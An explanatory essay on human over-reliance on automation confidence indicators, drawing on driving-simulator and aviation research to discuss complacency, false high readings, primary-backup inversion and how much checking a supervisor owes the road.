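# Over-trusting the confidence indicator: when supervisors watch the machine's self-report and not the task

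## What a confidence indicator is and what its supervisor is asked to do

A confidence indicator is any signal that shows a supervisor how well an automated system estimates it can handle the current situation. It can be a light, a bar, a number or a phrase. The supervisor is the person who must notice and correct the system's failures: the driver of a car that steers itself, a pilot with a computerised aid, or a radiologist whose software marks suspicious spots on a scan.

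In *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles*, Gaspar, Shull and colleagues (2019) ran sixty people through versions of a simulated drive at the University of Iowa, some with a confidence indicator and some without. The car steers itself along a rural interstate at 65 mph. The indicator, between the speedometer and the tachometer, is a small green picture of a road with a bar under it. A full green bar means full confidence in lane keeping. The driver answers trivia questions, thirty to a round, on a tablet to the right, and can earn an extra $15 for a good total. When the car starts to lose a lane line, the bar shrinks and turns yellow. Until then, nothing on the instrument panel gives the driver a reason to look up.

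Do supervisors in that position still check the road as often as they should, or do they check only the bar, making it a second automated system they can over-trust? What happens when the bar is full and green while the car is drifting out of its lane?

### The forms it takes

The simplest confidence indicator is a steady light that means "engaged". Strictly, it shows only that the system is on, but drivers probably read more into it. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, argue that users tend to assume a system works well once it is on, and that a warning will come if it doesn't. For a driver who assumes this, the light is a confidence indicator with only one value. In the 2017 Volvo S90 and Mercedes E-Class, a green steering-wheel symbol turned grey when the steering was on but not working properly. Carsten and Martens point out that a driver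 who is watching the road, as the driver should be, will notice such a subtle change only by chance. To notice it reliably, the driver would have to keep looking at the display.

Bars show more detail. The Iowa bar had three steps (green, yellow, red), and an earlier design by Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars in the instrument cluster. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Janssen, Rakotonirainy and colleagues (2024) put an uncertainty bar on a head-up display, right beside the video the driver was watching.

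Other designers based their indicators on the human body. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a schematic face with an uncertain expression, which appeared in the instrument cluster when the situation was unclear. The display showed confidence only by leaving that space empty. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, wanted more than two levels. They chose an animated heartbeat with a number next to it, because people have trouble telling slightly different facial expressions apart. The number rose linearly from 50 beats per minute, when the driver could see for more than a kilometre, to 140, when fog cut visibility to about 90 metres. The screen also flashed red for half a second at each increase. The "confidence" in that experiment was a function of the fog, and nothing in the simulated car estimated its own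 chance of failing.

Outside driving, confidence indicators are usually percentages or worded hedges. In its design guidance for app developers, Apple defines confidence as a measure of certainty for a result. Its example is a flight-search app that presents the estimate as advice, recommending that users wait because fares should fall over the next four weeks. In a chatbot's written answer, phrases like "probably" or "I'm not certain" serve a similar purpose.

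Some of these displays go up as confidence rises, and others go down. Here, a "high" reading means one that indicates high confidence, such as a full green bar or a slow heartbeat of 50.

### Takeover requests and attention reminders

A takeover request is an alert that the driver must resume control immediately, whereas a driver who sees a yellow confidence bar has to decide how to respond. In the Iowa car, the request was a red steering wheel with an audio warning, and it came when the car had already drifted onto the shoulder. The bar turned yellow five seconds before the request and turned red only when the request came, so it could give only five seconds' notice.

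An attention reminder is different again, because it reports on the driver. A camera detects that the driver's eyes have left the road, and the car prompts the driver to look back. Mehrotra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation*, a review for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, distinguish requests to intervene from requests to monitor the road more closely. They note that either the driver's inattention or a difficult road can set off such alerts. Only alerts set off by a difficult road give any information about how the automation is doing.

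General Motors' hands-free system, Super Cruise, shows all of this on one light bar at the top of the steering wheel. According to OnStar's *Super Cruise Steering Wheel Light Bar Indicators*, solid green means that the system is active and the driver can let go of the wheel. Flashing green means that the driver needs to pay attention to the road. Flashing red means that the driver must take the wheel immediately because, according to Cadillac, the system cannot operate properly. Gaspar and colleagues describe these lights as showing "system confidence" as well as takeover requests, which is broader than GM's own wording. A driver who looks up and sees the flashing green turn solid learns that the camera has detected their eyes on the road, but learns nothing new about the car.

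This is also roughly what buyers could get in 2026. Chevrolet's *Start driving hands-free with Super Cruise driver assistance technology*, which covers 2026 and 2027 models, describes a green icon and a green light bar for "engaged", plus a separate system that tracks the driver's head and eyes. GM's guides say the light bar can show solid green, flashing green, flashing red, or pulsing blue for manual steering, but none of these signals shows how well the system is performing on a graded scale. The aftermarket comma four, a $999 windscreen device that runs the driver-assistance software openpilot in more than 300 car models, does have a graded display. A ball on its screen rises and turns green as the software's confidence in its interpretation of the scene increases.

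### Who has to watch the road

Whether the trivia player is doing anything wrong depends on the car's level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual engineering standard, defines levels from 0 to 5, of which two matter here. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must watch the road the whole time. SAE International's public chart (2022) reads, "You must constantly supervise these support features". At Level 3 the car drives itself under limited conditions and the driver may look away, but "When the feature requests, you must drive". According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*, the driver may get at least a few seconds to prepare after that request.

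The same glance at a tablet is therefore a breach of duty at Level 2 and permissible at Level 3. A confidence indicator doesn't change this. SAE International leaves systems that only warn of hazards outside its scale because they do not alter the driver's role, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a bar that shows confidence. At Level 2 a yellow bar can be a reason to look harder, but the driver must keep watching even when the bar is green. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* lists constant driver attention as the first of its three principles, even though openpilot displays a confidence ball. Newer and more capable systems have not removed the duty either. In *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro*, Hogan describes a November 2026 ride through downtown San Francisco in a car that handled traffic lights, pedestrians and construction zones, and the person in the driver's seat was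 still legally the driver.

Carsten and Martens call the line between the two levels "both highly technical and highly tenuous". They doubt that drivers understand it, and they ask how someone who has not been watching would know what to do. They cite a 2012 simulator study in which drivers who had both speed control and hands-off lane keeping chose to watch a video for 43% of their motorway time, without being urged to.

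Level 3 also leaves a gap when the car fails without issuing a request, because the driver is allowed to look away and has nothing to respond to. Gaspar and colleagues deliberately tested this case in the Iowa study. They discuss the car as one with conditional automation, which is Level 3, yet in two of the eight takeovers no request came and the driver was still supposed to step in. For a driver who has that job and is using a tablet, the bar is almost the only source of information that is easy to check.

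### Why an average is not enough

Designers had good reason to want these displays. In aviation, operators usually know only a system's overall reliability, which makes it hard to decide, case by case, whether to follow its advice (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*).

Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose that an aid is right in 90% of cases. Eight cases in ten come in clear weather, where it is right 98% of the time, and two in ten come in fog, where it is right only 58% of the time:

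0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90

A supervisor who knows only the 90% has no reason to check the foggy cases more closely than the clear ones. With an indicator that reads high in clear weather and low in fog, the supervisor can move most of the checking to fog, where 84 out of every 100 failures happen, and catch far more for the same effort. The other 16 happen under a high reading, so a supervisor who stops checking in clear weather will miss all of them.

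McGuirl and Sarter tested a confidence indicator with thirty instructor pilots in a motion-base simulator. The pilots flew a series of 28 approaches with a neural-network-based aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half saw its confidence as it changed. The second group had significantly fewer stalls from icing, was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working, and judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. These results support confidence indicators on balance, but a group can do better overall and still do badly when the display is wrong.

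Carsten and Martens raise the more basic objection that it is unrealistic to expect a car's reliability to be known accurately at every moment, because systems fail unexpectedly and weather, other traffic and obstacles interfere. They grant that such knowledge would make it possible to work out how much attention each moment needs. But they also think drivers would not put up with a car that allowed a few seconds of other activity, then required them to watch the road for ten seconds, then allowed other activity again.

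### Trust, calibration and complacency

Much of the research on these displays uses terms from Lee and See (2004), who asked when trust in a machine is appropriate. In Kunze and colleagues' summary of their work, appropriate trust has three components. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Resolution is how finely that trust follows differences in capability. In the example above, a supervisor who trusts the aid equally in sun and fog has poor resolution. Specificity is how far the person distinguishes between the parts of a system. This matters for confidence indicators because the steering and the bar are separate parts, and a driver can have good grounds to trust one but much weaker grounds to trust the other.

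Trust has many definitions. For driving, Carsten and Martens define it as confidence that the system will do what the driver expects, to the driver's benefit. They include the benefit because a driver can correctly expect a bad system to behave badly, and that trust would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

Engineers use "calibration" differently, to mean how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An aid that reports 90% confidence and is right nine times in ten is calibrated in this sense, whatever its users believe about it. Apple warns developers to verify this match because higher confidence values don't automatically mean better results. From here on, "calibration" alone has the engineers' meaning, and "trust calibration" refers to the person. The two can differ greatly, but if a confidence bar is poorly calibrated, a driver whose trust follows it closely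 will have poorly calibrated trust too.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes justify. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), quoted by Kunze and colleagues, describe the underlying process as "an active reallocation of attention away from the automation to other manual tasks" under high workload. This description doesn't imply that the shift is a mistake, and sometimes it isn't one. Earlier work by Parasuraman and colleagues, summarised by Gaspar and colleagues, found poorer monitoring when a system's reliability was constantly high, but not when it varied between high and low. A confidence bar that is nearly always green and nearly always correct closely resembles the constantly reliable system. In indicator complacency, the supervisor accepts a high reading without making the checks of the task that are still warranted.

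### The four combinations

At any moment the automation is either coping or failing, and the indicator reads either high or low.

| | Indicator reads high | Indicator reads low |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation copes** | Normal running: doing nothing does no harm | False alarm: the supervisor checks and finds nothing wrong |
| **Automation fails** | False high reading: nothing on the display prompts the supervisor to act | Warned failure: the supervisor has a cue, and perhaps some time |

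The Iowa drive contained all four cases. For most of the forty minutes, the car drove without trouble and the bar stayed full and green. Four times the bar went yellow for five seconds and then filled again, though nothing was wrong. Six times it went yellow and a failure followed. Twice the car drifted onto the right shoulder while the bar stayed full and green.

The right-hand column of the table covers compliance, which means acting because a warning is showing, and the left-hand column covers reliance, which means doing nothing because no warning is showing. Reliance is harmless in the top row and dangerous in the bottom one, and the driver can tell the two apart only by checking the road.

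The bottom left cell matters most here. It overlaps with silent failure, which is failure without warning, but the two are not quite the same. A bar can stay full until a takeover request sounds, in which case the reading is falsely high but the failure is not silent. In the two worst Iowa events, the bar stayed green and no takeover request came.

Such cases also occur in cars already on sale. Carsten and Martens observed that these cars often showed they had detected the lane markings and drove out of the lane anyway. Writing about a proposed "health bar" for self-driving cars, they questioned whether self-diagnosis by a failing system is useful.

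## When watching the indicator counts as complacency

A driver who never looks up while the confidence bar is green may be careless or may be making sensible use of a good instrument. An observer can't tell which without a standard for how much checking is enough. Aviation researchers faced this problem first because pilots had warning devices to rely on decades before cars had confidence bars.

### A backup that becomes the primary

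An altitude alerter is a cockpit device that sounds a tone or lights a lamp as the aircraft approaches the altitude where the crew has set it to level off. Separately, one pilot, usually the one not flying, is supposed to read the altimeter and call out when 1,000 feet remain. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, reported that pilots very commonly wait for the alerter to sound before making the call. This is called "primary-backup inversion" because it reverses the intended order, in which the pilot's own vigilance is the first defence and the alerter is the second.

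It is hard to spot because the call still happens, more or less on time and in the right words. Anyone listening would think the cockpit had two defences when it has only one. The timing is also less reliable than it seems, because the industry never standardised how far ahead the tone should sound. Wiener mentions an airline, formed by several mergers, that had eight different models or locations of alerter across its DC-9 fleet.

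Wiener also reprints pilots' reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. In one, a first officer on a commuter aircraft describes flying with a captain who had recently moved from an aircraft with an alerter to one without. They had clearance to 4,000 feet and were passing 5,000 when a controller asked for their altitude. The first officer concluded that the captain had "subconsciously become dependent on that device". That may be wrong, because a supplementary report, apparently the captain's, says the pilot thought they had clearance to 10,000 feet. If so, an alerter set to 10,000 would not have warned them at 4,000 either.

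Wiener credits the term to earlier work with Renwick Curry. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, asked when operators treat alerts "as primary devices rather than as backup devices", and whether that is sound practice. They left both questions open. They also classified alarms as automation, because an alarm takes a monitoring task away from a person. By the same classification, the steering in the Iowa car automates control and the bar automates monitoring.

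*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mostly about control rooms in process plants, draws on vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Designers therefore have to leave the monitoring to an automatic alarm. Bainbridge then asks "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly". The operator is unlikely to notice, because a long period of trouble-free running will have dulled attention to the alarm as well.

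For rare events that someone must notice quickly, Bainbridge was willing to go as far as "alarms on alarms". A second alarm helps, but if it catches nine in ten of the failures that the first one misses, a person still has to catch the tenth and now has even less reason to be looking. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also called *Ironies of Automation*, points out that because the alert can malfunction, the operator still has to monitor continuously, which is the job the alert was meant to remove.

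One of the reports Wiener reprinted contains an answer to Bainbridge's question. A captain's altimeter had the wrong pressure setting and read 1,000 feet too high. The alerter used the same source, so it stayed silent while the aircraft descended to 10,700 feet, 300 feet below where it should have been. The other pilot noticed from a separate altimeter. Checking the alerter more often would not have helped either pilot.

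### Reliance, compliance and automation bias

Two takeoffs show different ways a crew can depend on a warning. In November 1976, as a DC-9 accelerated at Denver, its control column began to shake, which signals that the wing is about to stall. Airspeed and pitch looked normal, and the warning was false. The crew abandoned the takeoff and ran off the end of the runway, badly damaging the aircraft. Wiener and Curry, who describe the accident, think the pilots probably had little choice. In August 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-82 took off from Detroit without extending its flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed, and crashed onto a freeway. A voice warning should have alerted the crew, but it had no electrical power, for reasons that Wiener lists as unknown. The crew heard no warning, just as they would have if the flaps and slats had been set correctly.

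The Denver crew complied with a false warning. Detroit looks like a case of reliance on silence, though nobody can know how much those pilots were counting on the voice. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance from reliance in papers from 2001 and 2004. The distinction matters because, as Wickens and Colcombe explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, false alarms reduce compliance (the "cry wolf" effect) and misses reduce reliance. Earlier data from Dixon and Wickens (2006), among others, tend to support this.

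Wickens and Colcombe tested the pattern on student pilots, who used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, a stand-in for flying, while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. They had help from an alert that was right about three times in four. With the two-level version of the alert, each run had 80 aircraft, 46 of them on a conflicting course. In the first experiment, the alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. In the second, a more sensitive setting missed 4 conflicts and gave 16 false alarms, so the total number of errors was the same. With the sensitive setting, the pilots complied less with the alert and did better at the joystick task. Another version added a middle level for doubtful cases, which is close to a confidence indicator, but it brought no overall benefit over the two-level alert.

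The joystick result is roughly what Wickens and Colcombe had predicted. A pilot who can trust the silence has less need to look at the raw traffic and can attend to other things. The same reasoning is slightly awkward for car designers, because making a confidence bar quicker to turn yellow should reduce false high readings but also give drivers a better reason not to look at the road while the bar is green. A better indicator probably leads drivers to look at the road less, which worries people, though some of that change will be reasonable.

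Mosier and Skitka introduced the related term *automation bias* in the 1990s. It usually refers to decisions in which a person takes the machine's recommendation as a shortcut instead of looking for and weighing the evidence. Complacency refers to monitoring over time, and can happen even when the machine recommends nothing. The two overlap, and Parasuraman and Manzey treat them as products of the same failure of attention. A driver who yanks the wheel because the bar is mistakenly red shows something like automation bias, while one who sits through a drift because the bar is green may be showing indicator complacency. The second case is uncertain because of an objection that Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki published in 2000.

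### What an ideal observer would miss

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring the tendency towards complacency, identifies three elements common to most definitions: a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less often than some normative rate, and performs badly as a result. It also notes that researchers have often measured complacency simply as failing to detect an error or detecting it too slowly.

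Moray and Inagaki argue in *Attention and Complacency* that a missed failure cannot prove complacency, because even an observer who divided attention perfectly would miss some. Someone monitoring several sources should look most often at those that change fast or fail often, and only rarely at one that almost never fails. When that source does fail, the ideal observer will probably be looking at something else. To call a person complacent, an experimenter has to work out how often an ideal observer would have looked and show that the person looked less often.

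Suppose a car takes five seconds to go from the first visible drift to the shoulder, and the driver looks up briefly every twenty seconds. The driver will catch only one drift in four. To catch them all, the driver would have to look up every five seconds, or 360 times in a half-hour trip. If the car fails once in a thousand trips, that comes to 360,000 looks for every failure.

The Iowa simulator, by contrast, had eight failures in forty minutes, so a driver who looks up every five seconds makes 60 looks per failure. A schedule that would be excessive on a real motorway is clearly worthwhile in the laboratory, and a driver who arrives with motorway habits will miss failures at first without being complacent by motorway standards. Raw detection rates from simulators are therefore hard to interpret and risky to apply to the road.

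I don't think this objection dissolves complacency as a concept, though.

 It asks for a standard, and for a confidence indicator the standard is fairly easy to write down.

### A benchmark

Let *f* be the failure rate of the automation, say one failure per 1,000 trips. Let *m* be the indicator's miss rate, the share of those failures that happen while the reading is high. Let *d* be the chance that a driver who is watching the road catches a failure without help from the indicator. We assume for now that the driver always recovers from a failure that the indicator signals.

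A driver who watches only the indicator catches every signalled failure and none of the others, which leaves *f* × *m* uncaught. Watching only the road leaves *f* × (1 − *d*). A driver who does both misses a failure only if the indicator misses it and the driver's eyes miss it too, which leaves *f* × *m* × (1 − *d*). With *d* = 0.7, the results per 1,000 trips are:

| Driver watches | Uncaught failures | If *m* = 0.1 | If *m* = 0.4 |
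|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator only | *f* × *m* | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Road only | *f* × (1 − *d*) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both | *f* × *m* × (1 − *d*) | 0.03 | 0.12 |

A driver who watches only one thing is safer watching the indicator whenever *m* is below 1 − *d*, here 0.3. At *m* = 0.1, a driver who watches only the bar misses a third as many failures as one who watches only the road. At *m* = 0.4, the driver watching the bar misses more, though the display looks the same. In the Iowa drive, two of the eight failures came under a full green bar, so *m* was 0.25, and watching only the bar would be safer than watching only the road just for drivers who catch fewer than three in four failures by eye.

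The table also quantifies the effect of primary-backup inversion. A crew that reads the altimeter and also has the alerter is in the bottom row. If the pilots start waiting for the tone instead, they move to the top row, and with these numbers their uncaught failures more than triple.

Assuming that the driver rescues every signalled failure favours the indicator, and the Iowa bar gave only five seconds' notice before the takeover request. If drivers rescue only 80% of signalled failures, watching the indicator alone at *m* = 0.1 leaves 0.28 failures uncaught per 1,000 trips, which removes nearly all of its advantage over watching the road. But *d* = 0.7 may be too high for a driver watching the road. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance suggests that *d* falls on a long, dull drive. At *d* = 0.4, watching the road leaves 0.6 uncaught, which is worse than even the bad indicator. The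 bottom row also assumes that the driver is as good at spotting the failures that the indicator misses as any others. If the same faded lane line is hard for both the camera and the driver to see, watching both the indicator and the road helps less than the table suggests.

### How much a green bar should reassure

A high reading is real evidence, and a driver would be foolish to ignore it. Suppose the indicator also gives a false alarm on 5% of the trips where nothing goes wrong. In 100,000 trips there are 100 failures, and at *m* = 0.1 the reading is high for 10 of them. Of the other 99,900 trips, 95% also have a high reading, which is 94,905. By Bayes' rule, the chance of failure given a high reading is:

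10 ÷ (10 + 94,905) ≈ 1 in 9,500

Before the driver looks at the indicator, the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000. A high reading cuts that risk by a factor of more than nine, so some relaxation is justified. A low (yellow) reading raises it to 90 in 5,085, or about 1 in 57, so most yellow readings are false alarms, even from a good indicator. A driver who has sat through fifty harmless yellows may stop complying with them, which further weakens the assumption that drivers rescue every signalled failure.

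At *m* = 0.4, the chance of failure under a high reading is about 1 in 2,400. The driver has almost no way of discovering this, because the two indicators read high about equally often: over 100,000 trips, the worse one does so on 94,945 and the better one on 94,915. At two trips a day, a driver would see a false high reading about once every three and a half years with the worse indicator and once every fourteen years with the better one. *m* can also change with the conditions, so even a value learned on clear days might not hold on others.

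Whether skipping the road is complacent also depends on the stakes, which are part of the definition. Looking at the road as well as the indicator prevents *f* × *m* × *d* failures per trip. If an uncaught failure does $100,000 of harm on average, and watching the road for a whole trip takes effort worth $10 to the driver, then at *m* = 0.1 the watching prevents $7 of expected harm, which is less than the effort is worth. At *m* = 0.4 it prevents $28. By this reckoning, a driver who watches only the bar is relying on it reasonably at *m* = 0.1 and is complacent at *m* = 0.4, even though the driver's behavior and the green light are the same in both cases.

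The dollar figures are invented, and a higher figure for the harm from a crash reverses the first answer. If the average harm is $1 million, watching is worth $70 a trip even with the better indicator. Much of that harm also falls on other people, who have not agreed to the dollar value the driver puts on effort. This is one reason for a rule that drivers at Level 2 must always watch. The arithmetic still explains why the table's comparison of "indicator only" with "road only" cannot settle whether a driver is complacent. A driver who watches only the indicator can do better than one who watches only the road and still be complacent, if a few more glances would have prevented most of the remaining failures with little effort.

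### Hard cases

Suppose a Level 3 driver is reading a book because the manufacturer says that looking away is allowed. The bar is green, and the car drives into a barrier without a takeover request. The driver was not complacent, because Level 3 does not require drivers to check the road. The manufacturer took responsibility for failures that come without a request, and if *m* turns out to be 0.4, the mistake was to sell the car as Level 3. The Iowa drivers are harder to classify, because they were supposed to step in during the study even when no request came. That makes them supervisors, although some may understandably not have felt like supervisors.

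A Level 2 driver who looks at the bar every two seconds and never at the road would seem highly attentive if we measured only glances at the display. But checking the bar more often only helps the driver notice a yellow reading sooner. It does not change *m*, because a false high reading looks green however often the driver checks it. This is the clearest form of indicator complacency, and a study that counted "monitoring" glances without distinguishing where they landed would record it as diligence.

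A third driver looks up as often as the risk warrants, sees a clear lane and a green bar, and looks down at the speedometer. In that second the car swerves and hits a lorry. Moray and Inagaki's point is that sensible sampling leaves gaps, and a failure sometimes falls into one. The driver was right to rely on the car for that second and was unlucky. A Level 2 driver who never looks up is complacent even if they never crash. If the car fails on one trip in a thousand, most complacent drivers will get home safely, so the usual definition is better without its third part, that poor monitoring must lead to poor performance.

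A driver may also have good reason to believe that *m* is 0.1, perhaps because the carmaker published that figure, when it is really 0.4. With the $100,000 figures, that driver checks too little for the actual risk but enough for the risk as anyone could have known it. It seems better to use "complacency" for the mismatch between checking and actual risk, and to treat blame separately. Otherwise, if an indicator misled all drivers equally, none of them would count as complacent even though they all checked too little.

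### What an experiment has to contain

To show indicator complacency, an experiment needs a control group that drives the same car without the indicator. The 2012 simulator study with videos found that drivers of self-steering cars neglect the road anyway. If people with a green bar look at the road 40% of the time, they need to be compared with people who have the same steering, failures and secondary task but no bar. That group may also look at the road 40% of the time, in which case drivers are over-trusting the steering rather than the indicator.

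A test for complacency needs to measure attention to the road while the confidence reading is high, preferably with an eye tracker. A driver who misses a failure may not have been looking, may have looked at a reasonable rate and been unlucky, or may have seen the drift and reacted slowly. Only the first of these is a candidate for complacency, and even then the experimenter has to compare how often the driver looked with how often the failure rate and the stakes called for looking. A drop in road glances when the confidence bar is green shows that drivers rely on the bar, but not whether they rely on it too much.

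Finally, the indicator must sometimes read high during a failure. If it never does, *m* is zero, watching only the bar catches every failure, and the supervisors who watch it most are the most rational. Even when *m* is above zero, averages can hide the harm. Take 100 failures, with *m* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.7 as before. A group that watches only the bar misses 10, and a group that has no bar and watches the road misses 30, so the indicator looks like a clear success. But all 10 of the first group's misses happen under a green bar, and the second group would have caught 7 of them, which an experimenter who reports only the totals will not see.

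The order of events also matters. Drivers meet the first false high reading with whatever trust they have in the bar by then. Afterward they know that a green bar can be wrong, and a driver who has had two such surprises in forty minutes has learned something about *m* that would take years to learn on the road. Responses to the first false reading are therefore the closest to what an ordinary owner would do, and each driver can supply only one.

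## Whether an indicator draws attention away from the road

Two simulator experiments compared drivers who had a confidence indicator with drivers who had the same car without one, and the results seem to conflict. Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested 59 people in simulated snow, and those with the indicator looked away from the road more. Kunze and colleagues tested 34 people in simulated fog, and those with the indicator looked at the road more as the fog thickened. In both experiments, the drivers with the indicator coped better when the car needed help.

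### Snow and fog

Helldin's display was a stack of seven boxes on the dashboard that emptied as the automation became less reliable. A red marker beside level 2 showed the point below which the car's performance was no longer certain. Drivers knew they could keep using the automation while the reading stayed above the marker, according to *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a Toronto master's thesis that reused the design. Drivers with the display got more of their secondary task done than drivers without it, took over significantly faster when they had to, and trusted the car less.

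These drivers trusted the car less and still watched the road less, which is odd if trust in the car is what makes people look away. Perhaps they had moved some of their trust to the boxes. Someone who doubts the car but can see that it has five boxes left has a reason to go back to the tablet. Separate trust ratings for the car and the boxes would have tested this.

In Kunze's experiment, the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for twenty minutes while the driver searched for targets on an iPad fixed to the centre console. The automation failed once, when a stopped vehicle blocked the lane in thick fog while another car was passing on the right. A takeover request sounded seven seconds before the collision would have happened. Kunze and colleagues compared two 40-second stretches just before that request, one with a clear view and a heartbeat of 50, the other with the thickest fog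 and a heartbeat of 140. From the first stretch to the second, drivers with the heartbeat increased the time they spent looking at the road by 21.9 percentage points and reduced their time on the iPad by 22.1 points. Drivers without the heartbeat did not significantly change how they divided their time.

In this experiment, the indicator led people to look at the road. Both groups faced the same fog, but only the group with the heartbeat display responded much to it. Trust ratings followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, each of the three steps from clear air to thick fog lowered the display group's trust by about 16 points and the other group's by less than one point. The red flash at each increase probably helped, because someone working on a puzzle can easily miss fog that thickens gradually.

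The display also seems to have prepared drivers for the emergency. At the closest point, the display group was on average 2.77 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.64 seconds for the others. The display group's first reaction was not reliably faster (2.09 against 2.36 seconds), but they swerved less sharply. Halfway through the drive, the experimenters had frozen the simulation and asked four questions about the surrounding traffic. The display group got more answers right, with 88% correct against 59% on one question. So the extra safety margin probably came from knowing what was around the car before the alarm sounded.

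However, drivers spent 12.06% of the time before the takeover request looking at the heartbeat display. If that figure is an average over all 80 seconds, they looked at it for about 8% of the time in clear air and 16% in fog. If it covers only the foggy part, they looked at it for about 5% and 12%. Drivers with the heartbeat also solved fewer puzzles than the others, even when uncertainty was at its lowest, and rated their effort at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 3.7 for the others. They particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes.

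### What could reconcile the two results

Part of the conflict comes from what the researchers counted. Kunze and colleagues defined a "monitoring" glance as a look at the road, the instruments or the heartbeat. By their statistical model, the display group made about 10 more of these glances per minute than the other group in clear air and about 23 more in fog. Some of those glances were at the heartbeat, and a measure of time spent looking away from the road would count them against the driver. But the researchers also measured glances at the road separately, and these increased too, so the definition doesn't explain the whole conflict.

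The two headline results also answer different questions. Kunze's 0.219 is a change within one group as conditions worsened, and Helldin's is a difference between groups. Both can hold for the same drivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people without a display look at the road 45% of the time in any weather. People with one look at it 35% of the time in clear air and 65% in snow. If four-fifths of the trip is clear, the display group's average is:

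0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 65% = 41%

So they look away more than the others overall, but much less when it matters. If half the trip is snowy, their average rises to 50% and the comparison between the groups reverses, even though no one's habits have changed. This pattern would fit Helldin's drivers, who looked away more and took over faster, but it doesn't fully fit Kunze's, who did less of the secondary task even in clear air.

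That may be because of the task. Kunze's participants were told to search for targets whenever the automation was on, and searching for one shape among many similar ones keeps the eyes busy. Both groups rated the mental demand above the middle of the scale. Participants also had to look at the heartbeat to read it, and many of those glances took their eyes off the search. When people can pause and resume a task, a quick look at an indicator could instead let them work longer without interruption.

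What drivers knew about the reading probably also mattered. Helldin's red marker gave them a rule to carry on while the boxes stayed above it. Kunze's heartbeat display had no such threshold. A driver who sees 80 beats per minute knows that this is worse than 50, but not whether it is bad enough to stop doing puzzles, so the only way to feel safe is to keep checking. All of Kunze's participants had also heard that the car was fallible and had practised emergency manoeuvres, which may have made them warier than ordinary owners.

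Hopkins offers two other explanations for why some displays reduce work on the secondary task and Helldin's increased it. The first is that Helldin's car steered as well as controlling its speed, whereas the cars in the experiments that found a reduction controlled only their speed. The second is that Helldin's boxes were always visible, so drivers who checked them regularly could expect plenty of notice. Neither explanation fits Kunze's results, because that car also steered itself and the heartbeat was always visible, but the display group did less of the secondary task.

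The two experiments share a more serious limit, which is that both indicators followed the visibility outside the car. Kunze's heart rate tracked the fog, and the only failure came when the heart rate was at its maximum. The indicator therefore could not read "confident" while the car was failing, and the design guaranteed a miss rate of zero. In Helldin's experiment, a driver who saw a full stack of boxes risked little by looking away, so the result shows that drivers relied on the boxes but not whether they relied on them too much. Kunze's safety margin likewise doesn't show how the same people would have fared if the heartbeat had stayed at 50 with the stopped vehicle ahead.

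### Warnings that confidence has dropped

Some indicators appear only when the automation is uncertain. Beller and colleagues showed their uncertain face to one group of drivers and not to another, and had both groups use a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation while doing secondary tasks. When the automation failed, drivers who had the face had a longer time to collision, by an average of 1.1 seconds according to Hopkins. They also knew more about the car's fallibility and, unlike Helldin's drivers, trusted it more. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) also notes that displaying uncertainty raised trust in one earlier study and lowered it in another. One possible reason for the difference is that the face was absent most of the time and appeared three seconds before a doubtful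 situation, so drivers may have seen it as a helpful tip, whereas the boxes constantly reminded drivers that the car had limits.

Hopkins also describes a study by Stockert, Richardson and Lienkamp (2015) in which a bar under the speed reading changed from green to yellow to red. Drivers with the bar braked four seconds earlier on average when the automation failed. They did less of the secondary task than in a drive without the bar, and they trusted the car's speed control more. So drivers can trust the automation more without paying less attention to driving.

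These benefits depend on the warnings usually being right. In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016) had 34 volunteers take a 32-minute simulated highway drive with sixteen stretches where the car might lose its lane. A reduced-confidence notice meant only that the driver should be especially vigilant, and takeover requests came as a separate alert. The experimenters varied how often a failure followed the notice, whether the car drifted towards a busy lane or a wide shoulder, and whether the driver could see the cause. Drivers were least likely to take over before a drift began when many notices had proved false and the cause was invisible, and some of them also responded later. Fewer responses were late when a failure followed every notice.

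Tijerina and colleagues discuss this as a "cry wolf" effect. Visibility of the cause seems to matter because a driver who looks up and sees faded lane markings can confirm the notice, while one who sees an ordinary road can judge it only by past notices. The pattern was the same whichever way the car drifted, which is slightly worrying because one direction led into traffic. But there were only 34 people across eight combinations of conditions, or about four in each, so small differences could easily have gone unnoticed. Participants judged the notices useful and acceptable in every condition, even those where the notices were often wrong, so drivers' approval is a poor guide to whether an indicator works.

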